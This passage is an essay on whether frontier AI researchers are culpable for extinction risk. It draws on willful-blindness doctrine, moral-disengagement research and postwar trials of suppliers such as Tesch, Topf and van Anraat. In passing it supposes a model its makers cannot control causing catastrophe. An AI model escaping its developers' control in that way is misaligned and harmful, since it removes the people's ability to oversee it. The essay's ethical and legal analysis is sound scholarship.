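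Anna doesn't know. Ben is willfully blind, meaning he suspects a fact is true and deliberately avoids finding out. Clara engages in motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion she wants steers her thinking without her noticing. Dan knows but isn't paying attention. If all four contribute equally to the next model, any difference in their culpability must come from what was in their minds and what they could have done about it.

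### When not knowing is an excuse

Ignorance of the facts normally excuses people. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of someone who punches what he thinks is a pillow but is actually a person. Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project had this kind of excuse, because they didn't know what they were making.

Ignorance excuses a person much less if they ought to have asked. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, so hardly anyone on the technical staff could claim never to have heard of it. Anna can still say she didn't know about one particular report, but whether this excuses her depends on her job. If she was supposed to check the safety results before starting the next training run, she should have looked for them.

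### The copied deep fryer

The best-known American test for willful blindness comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, wanted to supply a similar fryer to an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product had no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

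Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and there was no direct evidence that it knew about SEB's until SEB sued its customer. The Court held that willful blindness could take the place of knowledge if two things were true:

1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

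Pentalpha met both requirements, since it had copied a product it knew to be valuable and hadn't told its own lawyer about the copying, the one useful clue. The Court contrasted willful blindness with recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and with negligence, in which the person should have known of the risk but didn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) points out that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The outcomes of war-crimes trials of suppliers have also depended on what the defendants knew.

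Ben is a borderline case. He strongly suspects that the report is bad, but he has only left it unopened. Under Sarch's definition, he would be willfully ignorant because he deliberately passed up a reasonable chance to find out. The Court spoke of active efforts, so Ben might have to do a little more to meet its standard, such as asking the safety team to take him off its mailing list.

The test applies less well to extinction than to the report. Many worried researchers put the risk at 10 or 20 percent, which we wouldn't ordinarily call a high probability. Sarch thinks that a suspicion of 30 or 40 percent can be enough, and that the threshold may vary with the harm at stake. But Ben can't learn whether AI will kill everyone by opening a document. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, explains that someone who couldn't have found out the truth may be reckless for going ahead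 but isn't willfully blind. So we can accuse researchers of willful blindness about facts they could check, such as whether a model failed a test or whether anyone has a plan for controlling the next one. If they go ahead when nobody can know the outcome, we should accuse them of recklessness instead.

### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Courts have traditionally said that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Sarch imagines a car company's chief executive who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention it again. He seems no better than an executive who knows about the fraud and lets it continue. If the law excused him, other executives would have a reason to stay ignorant too.

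But people also avoid knowledge for respectable reasons. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, observes that criminal defense lawyers rarely ask their clients, "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that such lawyers are justified in remaining ignorant, as are some doctors who don't ask whether their patients are telling the truth. In her view, avoiding knowledge is culpable only if the decision to avoid it was unjustified.

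A frontier lab can have a good reason to restrict access to its test results, since they might help someone misuse the model. A researcher who respects that restriction isn't willfully blind, but she can still ask whether anyone with the authority to stop the training run has read the results.

Luban, among others, has proposed a test based on what the person would have done if they had known. If Ben would have carried on even after reading the report, his ignorance made no difference to his conduct, so he is as bad as someone who read it and carried on. If he would have resigned, he seems less bad. But Ben may have left the report unopened because he suspected that he would have to resign if he read it. In that case he has found a way to care about safety without having to give up his job, and it isn't obvious that we should think better of him for it.

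*Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2014) rejects both Luban's and Hellman's versions and bases its own on a duty of reasonable investigation. A person who suspects something and breaks that duty can be as culpable as one who knows. This seems the most useful approach for a large company, because the duty can vary with the job. A chief scientist who approves training runs has to read the safety reports, but an office cook who has heard the same rumors does not.

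In one of Sarch's harder cases, as Simons describes it, a drug company declines to study the risk to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others who need it now. Even if that is the wrong decision, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing that it will harm those patients. The comparison would give only weak support to an AI company that cited the medicines its models could discover, because the drug endangers a few people to help many, while a model that nobody can control endangers everyone. Delay is also a weaker reason for not opening a report, which takes much less time than a clinical study.

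Managers can also keep other people ignorant. Sarch argues that when employees culpably stop information from reaching others in a company, the law may treat the company as knowing it. If Anna's manager hid the report from her, Anna may be innocent, but the company can't use her ignorance as a defense.

Simons thinks the willful blindness doctrine is sound in principle but wants American courts to narrow it or stop using it until researchers show that juries can apply it fairly. Doubt about juries is a good reason to be careful about convicting people, but Ben can still apply the test to himself, since he knows why he didn't open the report.

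### How often do people choose not to know?

In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, showed how readily people avoid learning that they might hurt someone. Each participant chose between two options that paid money to the participant and to a stranger. There were two versions of the game, and participants did not know which one they were playing:

| | You get | Stranger gets, if your interests conflict | Stranger gets, if they don't |
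|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

A participant could find out which version it was by clicking a button, which was free, but 44 percent chose without clicking. In the version where the participant's and the stranger's interests conflict, a fair-minded person might give up a dollar so that the stranger gets four more. Participants who could leave the consequences uncertain were significantly less generous than those who knew how their choice would affect the stranger.

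Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result with a double-blind design, which makes it less likely that participants were just trying to look good to the experimenter. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, compiled figures from 14 published studies that used the game. Of the 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45 percent) stayed ignorant, though rates in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent.

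*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) was the first meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of participants avoided information that was easy to get. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

Some people who skip the button aren't looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua say that inattention or muddled thinking may explain a sizable portion of the choices, and that experiments in Norway and with donations found no effect. But people seek information more readily when it won't make them feel obliged to do anything, which suggests that many are looking for an excuse.

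Small changes in the setting strongly affect whether people stay ignorant. In one experiment, the rate of ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look at the payoffs, and fell again when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. Time pressure made people look less often, and a lab racing its competitors is already under that pressure. A frontier lab could easily make seeing the default by sending every failed safety test to everyone who worked on the model instead of leaving it on a server.

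We shouldn't apply the percentages to AI researchers, though. The participants gained a dollar by hurting a stranger they would never meet. A researcher stands to gain a career, which gives her a stronger motive to avoid bad news, but she is also one of the people at risk, which gives her a stronger motive to find out. Nobody can learn how dangerous AI is by clicking a button, so a researcher who hasn't settled the question may just find it hard rather than be avoiding the answer.

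### Believing what the work requires

Clara did open the report, so she can't be willfully blind to what is in it. Sarch describes a similar failure by a dinner party host who should realize that the salad dressing might contain traces of seafood, but whose dislike of the allergic guest keeps the thought from occurring to him. He never decides to ignore the danger. Sarch classes this as negligence, but thinks the law could treat such a person as reckless in bad enough cases.

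Yoshua Bengio describes his own reasoning of this kind in his open letter of October 2026. He writes that for a long time he minimized his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix the problem in time. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he could no longer reconcile this with what he saw, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

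His account is valuable because few scientists of his standing have admitted so much against themselves. But he wrote it about four years after he changed his mind, in a letter urging others to do the same, and converts may exaggerate their earlier blindness. Before 2022, many careful researchers also thought dangerous AI was decades away, and they could have been honestly wrong. His belief that others would find the fixes is better evidence of self-deception, because it excused him from working on the problem and he mentions no grounds for it.

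If his account is right, motivated reasoning kept him comfortable while the danger looked distant, but failed once the evidence became vivid enough. Clara could notice it in herself earlier by asking whether she would have searched as hard for a flaw if the model had passed the test.

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling guilty about it. He called this moral disengagement and identified eight mechanisms, to which the following table adds invented examples from a frontier lab:

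| Mechanism | How it works | What a researcher might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presenting the harm as serving a good cause | "We're going to cure cancer." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Giving the harm a milder name | "There could be some bad outcomes." |
| Advantageous comparison | Comparing the conduct with something worse | "Our competitors are much less careful." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Putting it on those in authority | "I don't decide what we release." |
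| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreading it over a group | "Thousands of people work on this." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignoring or playing down the harm | "It was only a test." |
| Dehumanization | Denying the victims full human worth | "We're just one stage in evolution." |
| Attribution of blame | Holding the victims responsible | "People wanted these products." |

There is fairly good evidence that people use these mechanisms, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms cause the harm. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of prison staff in three southern American states. The people who carried out executions offered the most justifications and disowned responsibility most, while those who comforted the prisoners and families rejected such reasoning. But the executioners may have adopted their justifications after taking the job. A 2014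 meta-analysis by Gianluca Gini and colleagues found a modest correlation, about 0.28, between moral disengagement and aggression in children and teenagers, but here too the disengagement may have followed the aggression.

Experiments provide better evidence of causation for some of the mechanisms. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they had overheard someone describe those people as animal-like, and when they shared responsibility for the shock level with others. This supports dehumanization and diffusion of responsibility, but not the other mechanisms, and giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from training a model.

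An argument that relies on one of these mechanisms may still be correct. "Our competitors are much less careful" is an advantageous comparison, but it may be true, and it is close to the argument Carlsmith considered at length before joining Anthropic. The mechanisms are most useful as a warning to researchers to recheck any argument that lets them keep their jobs.

### "Technically sweet"

Dan is fascinated by his work, as Rotblat said many of his colleagues at Los Alamos were. He has neither avoided the facts nor explained them away. J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the most famous description of this fascination in April 1954, at his security clearance hearing, when he was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientific advisers that opposed a crash program to build one. The design available then was poor, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam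 found a much better one, and Oppenheimer's resistance faded.

He testified that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that," and that the only questions left were the military, political and humane ones about what to do with the weapon. He also stated a general rule, which he said had applied to the atomic bomb: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and you argue about what to do with it afterward.

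Oppenheimer had a motive for putting it this way. His accusers were treating his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a sign of disloyalty, so it helped him to say that his doubts had faded once the physics improved. But Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, gave a similar account at the same hearing. He testified that the scientists there had started thinking about the moral implications only around the time the bomb fell on Japan.

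Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for their work on deep learning, knowingly repeated Oppenheimer's remark. According to a 2015 article in *The New Yorker*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, *The New York Times* reported that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer but no longer did.

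Fascination explains why Dan forgot the report, but it is a poor excuse. A father who gets absorbed in a novel while his toddler is in the bath may not notice that he has stopped watching. We blame him anyway, because he knew beforehand that novels absorb him and could have left the book downstairs. Dan can't remind himself of the danger while he is lost in a problem, but he can arrange to have lunch every month with a friend who will ask about it.

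Oppenheimer's rule is also much more dangerous for AI than it was for bombs. The physicists could build a bomb and then debate its use, because somebody still had to decide to drop it. If the danger is a model that its makers can't control, catastrophe may immediately follow technical success, so any debate about what to do with the model has to happen before it works.

### People who say the risk is high

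Evan Hubinger can't claim ignorance of a danger that he has publicly put above 10 percent, and neither can any colleague who makes a similar estimate. They haven't avoided the question or reasoned their way to a comforting answer about the size of the risk. If their work adds to that risk without a good enough justification, it is reckless. A safety researcher may well have a better justification than a colleague who trains models.

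Simons quotes a principle of Sarch's: if two people do the same thing and everything else is equal, the one who is more confident that it is harmful is more culpable. A training researcher who believes the risk is 20 percent is then more to blame than one who believes it is 1 percent, which is right if both estimates are honest. The principle doesn't penalize candor about the risk, because it concerns what people believe and not what they say. A researcher can't reduce her culpability by keeping her estimate quiet. Nor does the principle show that Clara is less to blame if she reached 1 percent by explaining away every bad result, because then everything else isn't equal.

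People who say publicly that the risk is high can still fail to think about it at work. A researcher can put the risk at 10 percent in an interview on Monday and approve a shorter safety test on Tuesday without connecting the two. Writing her estimate at the top of the approval form she has to sign would help.

Some critics accuse AI workers in general of willful ignorance. They say these workers are clever, have mostly heard the arguments, and have chief executives who admit the danger, yet they take enormous salaries and don't ask what their work might do. The usual reply is that many of them have examined the arguments and disagree, because they think either that the danger is small or that their own work reduces it.

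The reply is partly right. A researcher who has read the best case against her work and found it unconvincing has not avoided knowledge, even if she is mistaken. Critics also can't fairly accuse the same person of both knowing that she endangers everyone and refusing to find out. But she could still have Clara's problem, and a large salary makes that more likely. Someone could also have read everything and still be wrong about whether the end of humanity would be bad, which is a different kind of mistake. The charge of willful ignorance fits best when a researcher suspects that the arguments are strong and has put off reading them for years.

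Accusing people may even make them more likely to avoid information. Linh Vu, the meta-analysis's lead author, suggests that a strongly moralistic tone has this effect because it threatens people's self-image, though she says researchers need to test this more systematically. If she is right, critics who call AI workers evil may get fewer of them to read the arguments than critics who just send them the failed safety test.

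Critics can also reason toward the conclusions they want. Someone who gave up a fortune by resigning would like to believe the danger was real, and a commentator whose readers expect alarm has little reason to look for good news. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero when he asked researchers to leave frontier labs. But his motives don't determine whether he is right that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and people inside those companies are better placed than he is to check.

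## When have suppliers and engineers been convicted for mass killing?

Since 1945, several courts have tried people who supplied the means of mass killing but killed nobody themselves. The accused dealt in insecticide, ovens, chemicals, cement and oil, and most said they had not known what their customers or partners were doing. No court has tried anyone for helping to build a dangerous AI, so these trials are the closest legal guide to what its builders might be held responsible for.

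| Accused | What they supplied | Charge | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Tesch, Karl Weinbacher and Joachim Drosihn (British court, 1946) | Zyklon B, an insecticide that the SS used in gas chambers | Supplying gas for the killing of Allied nationals, a war crime | Death for Tesch and Weinbacher, acquittal for Drosihn |
| Three executives of IG Farben (American court, 1948) | The same gas, through a company that IG Farben partly owned | War crimes and crimes against humanity | Acquittal on the gas charge |
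| Engineers of Topf and Sons (Soviet authorities, 1948) | Crematorium ovens and gas-chamber ventilation | Helping the SS to kill prisoners | 25 years in labor camps for three of them |
| Frans van Anraat (Dutch courts, 2005 to 2009) | A chemical for making mustard gas | Complicity in genocide and in war crimes | Conviction for war crimes only, 16 and a half years |
| Lafarge and former executives (French court, 2026) | Money for armed groups in Syria | Financing terrorism and breaking sanctions | Conviction, with appeals pending |
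| Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter of Lundin Oil (Swedish court) | Roads, exploration plans and requests for army protection in Sudan | Complicity in grave war crimes | Judgment due in February 2027 |

### The men who sold Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned Tesch and Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that killed lice and other vermin in ships, barracks and camps. He said in a sworn statement, now at The National Archives in London, that the firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. Zyklon B was almost pure prussic acid. The firm took the orders, and the manufacturer sent the gas straight to customers, including the SS. At Auschwitz the SS used some of it to murder close to a million people, most of them Jews.

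A British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Weinbacher, and his senior technician Drosihn in March 1946. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) reports that the Judge Advocate, the lawyer who advised the officers hearing the case, told them they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known what it was for. The trial was mostly about whether the accused had known.

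Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had found a travel report by Tesch in the firm's files. According to Sehm, it described a meeting at which army leaders complained that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was unhygienic, and proposed killing them with prussic acid instead. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as his firm did to kill vermin, and offered to train the SS. Sehm took a note of this home, then burned it the next day on a friend's advice. One of the firm's stenographers had read in a report that the gas could kill people. Another said that Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that it was already killing people, and that he seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

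There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people. The prosecution relied on his position. He ran the firm while Tesch traveled, for up to 200 days a year, and had access to all the books and reports. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and Weinbacher earned a commission on profits, so he had a reason to look at the figures. His lawyer pointed out that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so even the murder of a million people would hardly have shown in the sales. The court convicted him anyway, and he was hanged with Tesch.

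Drosihn was a zoologist who fumigated ships and checked that delousing chambers worked, including those in two concentration camps. He testified that he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and had told Tesch so. The Judge Advocate said that nothing Drosihn knew about the use of the gas could make him guilty unless he had been able to influence or prevent its supply to Auschwitz. The officers acquitted him.

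They gave no written reasons, so we can't be sure that his lack of influence decided the matter, and the evidence that he knew about the gassing was also weak. But the prosecutors seem to have followed a similar principle in choosing whom to charge. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that nobody was prosecuting Sehm or the stenographer who had read the report, although both said they had known about the killing, or at least that it was possible.

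After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have found other means if Tesch had refused to cooperate. Weinbacher's lawyer suggested that an employee might have thought the use of the gas was his employer's responsibility. Neither argument persuaded the court to spare the two men, and people still give both as excuses for working on dangerous projects.

### The shareholders

The chemical company IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, which supplied large quantities of Zyklon B to the camps. Three IG Farben executives tried at Nuremberg (Mann, Hoerlein and Wurster) sat on Degesch's 11-member supervisory board, according to the judgment in the Mazal Library.

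The Nuernberg Military Tribunal was not convinced that the three had any "persuasive influence" over how Degesch was managed, or any significant knowledge of what its customers did with the gas. The board seldom met. Degesch was based in the building of another shareholder, Degussa, and recruited its office staff from there. The judges also refused to infer knowledge from the large shipments to concentration camps, because crowded and filthy camps would need a lot of insecticide anyway.

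The Hamburg court had judged the same kind of evidence more harshly when it convicted Weinbacher. This may be because Weinbacher ran his firm from day to day, whereas the IG Farben executives attended occasional meetings. But one court may also have been more willing to convict than the other, and Weinbacher's case was the more borderline of the two.

TU Freiberg's *The Corporation on Trial* reports that the American judges did punish the company's use of prisoners at Auschwitz and its looting of chemical plants in Poland and Norway. Thirteen executives received between one and a half and eight years in prison, and ten went free, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

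Gerhard Peters, who ran Degesch, was in a worse position than its board because an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, had told him that the gas would kill people and had asked for a version without the usual warning smell. A court in Frankfurt convicted Peters in 1949 but, despite what he knew, acquitted him at a retrial in 1955 because nobody could prove that the gas he supplied to Gerstein had killed anyone.

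### The crematorium engineers

Topf and Sons of Erfurt made brewing equipment and municipal crematoria before the war. Its engineer Kurt Prüfer designed ovens for Auschwitz and other camps, and his colleague Karl Schultze designed the ventilation that cleared gas from the gas chambers at Birkenau, the main killing site at Auschwitz. In 1942 their senior colleague Fritz Sander applied for a patent on a furnace that would burn corpses continuously. The SS accounted for about 2 percent of the firm's sales, so the firm could have survived without this work.

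The Soviets arrested the three men in March 1946, along with Gustav Braun, who managed production. Prüfer told his interrogators he had known since the spring of 1943 that the SS was killing innocent people in gas chambers at Auschwitz and burning the bodies in the crematoria. Sander said he had seen it as his duty to use his expertise for Germany, just as an aircraft engineer builds planes that also kill people. He died in custody within weeks. In 1948 the Soviets sentenced the other three to 25 years in labor camps. Prüfer died there in 1952, and Schultze and Braun came home in 1955.

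There was no public trial, so the case has little value as a precedent, and we should be wary of confessions to Stalin's police. But the firm's letters support the main point. In March 1943 it wrote to the SS about finding devices for one of the crematoria that could detect traces of prussic acid, which an ordinary crematorium would not need.

The Topf engineers were employees, as Drosihn was, so being on the technical staff doesn't protect a person from conviction. Drosihn's work was killing lice, and others in his firm arranged the sales to Auschwitz. Prüfer and Schultze designed the equipment that the SS used to murder people and destroy their bodies.

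### The chemical dealer

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses this chemical in dyeing, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Saddam Hussein's government made the gas and used it against Iranians and its own Kurdish population, most notoriously in the town of Halabja in 1988.

The Dutch courts did not believe Van Anraat's claim that he had thought the chemical was for textiles. He had kept supplying it after United Nations experts confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas had harmed Iranian soldiers. Under Dutch law the prosecution had to show only that he knowingly accepted a considerable chance that people would be gassed, not that he wanted this. A court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years in 2005, an appeal court raised this to 17, and the Dutch Supreme Court took off six months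 in 2009 because the case had lasted so long.

The courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, although the same sales made him an accomplice to another crime. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part, and the judges were not satisfied that he knew Saddam's government had that intention toward the Kurds.

### Cement in Syria and oil in Sudan

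Lafarge, a French cement company, opened a plant in northern Syria in 2010, shortly before the civil war. In 2012 it evacuated its foreign staff but kept its Syrian workers at the plant, and its subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to let people and materials through. JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that on April 13, 2026, a Paris court convicted the company and several former executives of financing terrorism. The court put the payments at nearly 5.6 million euros. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five.

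The defendants said the armed groups had extorted the money. The court replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant when the demands began, and had received benefits in return, including open roads, raw materials and protection from Turkish competitors. It also rejected the argument that keeping the plant open was good for the Syrian workers, several of whom described kidnappings, snipers and being threatened with dismissal if they stayed at home.

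The company and eight other defendants have appealed, according to Arab News' *Cement maker Lafarge appeals terrorism funding condemnation*. Lafont and Herrault went to prison immediately after the verdict, but the Paris Court of Appeal later released them under supervision until the new trial, as CemNet's *Former Lafarge executives released pending Syria terrorism appeal* reports.

Nobody at Lafarge has been convicted of taking part in the killing, but a separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity is still open. An appeal court dropped that charge in 2019, reasoning that Lafarge had paid Islamic State to keep a plant running and not to be associated with its crimes. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, reversed this decision in *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021). It held that someone who helps a criminal group is an accomplice if he knows that the group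 is committing or will commit crimes against humanity and that his help makes them easier, even if he does not belong to the group, share its plan or approve of its crimes. Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022) explains that a company's business reasons are a motive and have no bearing on intent, so they do not shield it from liability.

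The judges wrote that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, even though crimes against humanity become possible only through many such acts of help. This reasoning is relevant to any large project.

The Swedish case concerns an oil company's alleged influence over an army. Åklagarmyndigheten's 2021 statement of the charge, *Prosecution for complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, describes how Lundin Oil found oil in 1999 in Block 5A, an area of southern Sudan. A local peace agreement had made southern forces responsible for security there, but the Sudanese army moved in anyway, and the company then asked the government to put the army in charge. The prosecutors say the company knew that the army would have to take the area by force. They also say that the company told the government where it planned to explore next and promised to build roads in places the army did not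 yet control. The army and an allied militia bombed civilians, shot them from helicopters and burned their villages and crops.

Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter deny the charge. The prosecutors say that both men had a decisive influence on the company's business in Sudan, and that when they made their demands, they either understood how the army would fight or were indifferent to it. The prosecutors also want the company, now called Orron Energy, to forfeit profits. Orron's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023) puts the claim at 2.38 billion kronor, up from 1.39 billion in 2021. Orron disputes both the claim and the method used to calculate it.

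The trial ended on May 28, 2026. The judges have postponed their decision from December 3, 2026, to February 17, 2027, because they need more time to write it, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). In Johansson's *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* (2026), a defense lawyer said that anything but a complete acquittal was unthinkable.

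### How much help is enough?

In 1998 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the postwar trials, including the Zyklon B case, to work out what makes someone an accomplice in international law. It concluded that the person's help, encouragement or moral support must have a substantial effect on the crime, but that the prosecution does not have to prove the crime would have failed without it. A supplier can therefore be guilty even if the killers could have bought from a competitor. Causal theories of complicity reach roughly the same conclusion.

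No court has said what percentage counts as substantial. Van Anraat's thousand tons were clearly enough, and the French judges thought that several million dollars for a purely criminal organization was also enough. Sehm contributed far less, as a bookkeeper for a firm that supplied Auschwitz, and nobody seems to have considered charging him.

The test looks at effects, so it can excuse people who behaved very badly. Peters went free because the prosecution could not connect his deliveries to any deaths. Drosihn's case concerns a slightly different question, whether the person had any influence over the harmful part of the business. The Nuremberg judges also looked for such influence when they acquitted the IG Farben executives, and the Swedish prosecutors have taken care to allege it.

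### Knowledge or purpose?

Courts and lawmakers disagree more about the accomplice's state of mind. Under a knowledge standard, a supplier is guilty if he knows that his goods will help someone commit the crime. Under a purpose standard, he must also want them to help. Tesch illustrates the difference, since he apparently knew what the SS was doing but probably sold the gas for the money.

The Hamburg court asked only whether Tesch knew. Judges in another Nuremberg trial took a different approach to Karl Rasche, a banker whose bank had lent money to SS businesses that used slave labor. They thought he probably knew how the SS would use the loans, and they said that such lending "may well be condemned from a moral standpoint", but they did not regard it as a crime. It is hard to see why knowledge was enough to hang Tesch but not to convict Rasche over the loans. The gas was more directly involved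 in the killing, but that seems to be a difference in what the men contributed rather than in what they knew.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains both standards. Two parts of Article 25(3) matter here:

- **Paragraph (c)** covers anyone who helps with a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime".
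- **Paragraph (d)** covers anyone who intentionally contributes in some other way to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The person must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime".

Under paragraph (c), Tesch could argue that his purpose was profit. Some lawyers think this defence would work, while others think that deliberately handing over the goods, knowing what they are for, is enough to convict. Paragraph (d) would probably cover him either way, because the SS was a group with a common purpose and he knew what it intended. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga under paragraph (d) and sentenced him to 12 years. Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, had helped to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges required a significant contribution, which is generally considered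 a lower threshold than a substantial one.

So the Rome Statute is less lenient toward suppliers than paragraph (c) suggests, at least when they deal with an organized group. But under Article 30, people who do not mean to bring about a result can be held responsible only if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Those words do not cover someone who thinks it merely might occur. The Dutch standard of accepting a considerable chance and the Swedish standard of indifference are both broader.

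### Goods with ordinary uses

Tesch's lawyer argued that Zyklon B was a legitimate product that saved soldiers from typhus, so supplying it could be a war crime only if the gas was necessarily meant for killing people. He said this would be true even if Tesch had known something about the killing. Nearly every supplier since has made the same argument.

The court can't have accepted that. If it had, nobody could be guilty of supplying trucks, chemicals or computers to murderers, since all have innocent uses. But ordinary uses still matter as evidence. A man who sells insecticide to a camp full of lice can reasonably believe it is for the lice, so the prosecution has to show that this seller knew it would be used to kill people.

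When a product has an ordinary use, prosecutors usually prove that the supplier knew about the killing by finding something that use doesn't explain. With Topf it was the prussic acid detectors, and with Peters it was the request to leave out the warning smell. The quantity supplied is weaker evidence than it looks, as Weinbacher's lawyer showed. Money paid to Islamic State hardly raises the problem of an ordinary use, because the French judges treated the group as an organization with a purely criminal purpose.

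The problem is harder when the customer does both lawful and criminal things. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting a war and also massacring civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced him to 27 years, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2013 because he had not specifically directed the help toward the crimes. Less than a year later, a different panel of appeal judges rejected that requirement. If the requirement had stood, a supplier who knew about the crimes could have avoided conviction by sending goods that the customer also needed for something lawful.

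### What carries over to AI researchers

A prosecutor could not simply apply these cases to AI research. Each concerned people who had already been killed, mostly by organizations that witnesses could identify, whereas extinction from AI is a disputed future risk. Complicity also requires a crime. If a company that fears extinction loses control of its model, the resulting disaster would not be a war crime, a genocide or a crime against humanity, because each requires someone to intend certain acts against people.

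If a company planned to kill people in order to replace them with AI, murdering civilians under that plan could be a crime against humanity under existing law. A researcher who knew of the plan and knowingly helped would be in much the same position as Tesch once the killing began, and working for a salary would not excuse her any more than working for profit excused him. But a leader who merely expects AI to succeed us, or hopes that people will choose to hand over to it, has no such plan. Van Anraat's acquittal on the genocide charge shows that a helper's guilt can depend heavily on what he knew about the leader's aims. An employee of an avowed successionist may know a good deal more about her leader's aims than van Anraat did about Saddam's, but she could know his philosophy without knowing that he means to kill.

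These cases also involved a different kind of knowledge. Sehm read that the army proposed to gas people. A training researcher may believe there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, which is far too low to meet Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The Dutch standard comes closer, but the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a 2003 HIV case that what counts as a considerable chance does not depend on how bad the result would be. The court's rule would therefore treat a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as a 10 percent chance of a broken arm. This may be sensible for criminal law, which has to be predictable, but it is a poor guide to morality, because most of us would risk a broken arm for a good enough reason but would want the risk of extinction stopped.

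More strangely, the Swedish standard would make a researcher who worries about extinction safer from conviction than a colleague who has heard the same arguments and doesn't care, because the worried researcher isn't indifferent. The colleague does seem to have the worse attitude, but both add equally to the danger if they do the same work.

These cases apply most directly to AI labs on the question of influence. Drosihn could neither arrange nor stop the sales to Auschwitz, and an accountant or a cook at a frontier lab has similarly little influence over its training runs. In the 2021 Lafarge ruling, the judges refused to restore a charge of endangering the Syrian workers against the group's head of security, because his job was to assess threats and make recommendations, and nobody had shown that he held the employer's duty to keep staff safe. A safety researcher who can only make recommendations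 might argue the same.

A training researcher would find it harder to rely on Drosihn's acquittal. She may have no say over which models the company builds, but she makes them, as Prüfer made the ovens, and he was in the labor camp while his firm's surviving owner was free in West Germany. She has very little influence if that means the power to stop the project, but a lot if it means shaping the dangerous thing itself. The Judge Advocate asked about the power to stop the project, but Drosihn's work did not go into the gas at all.

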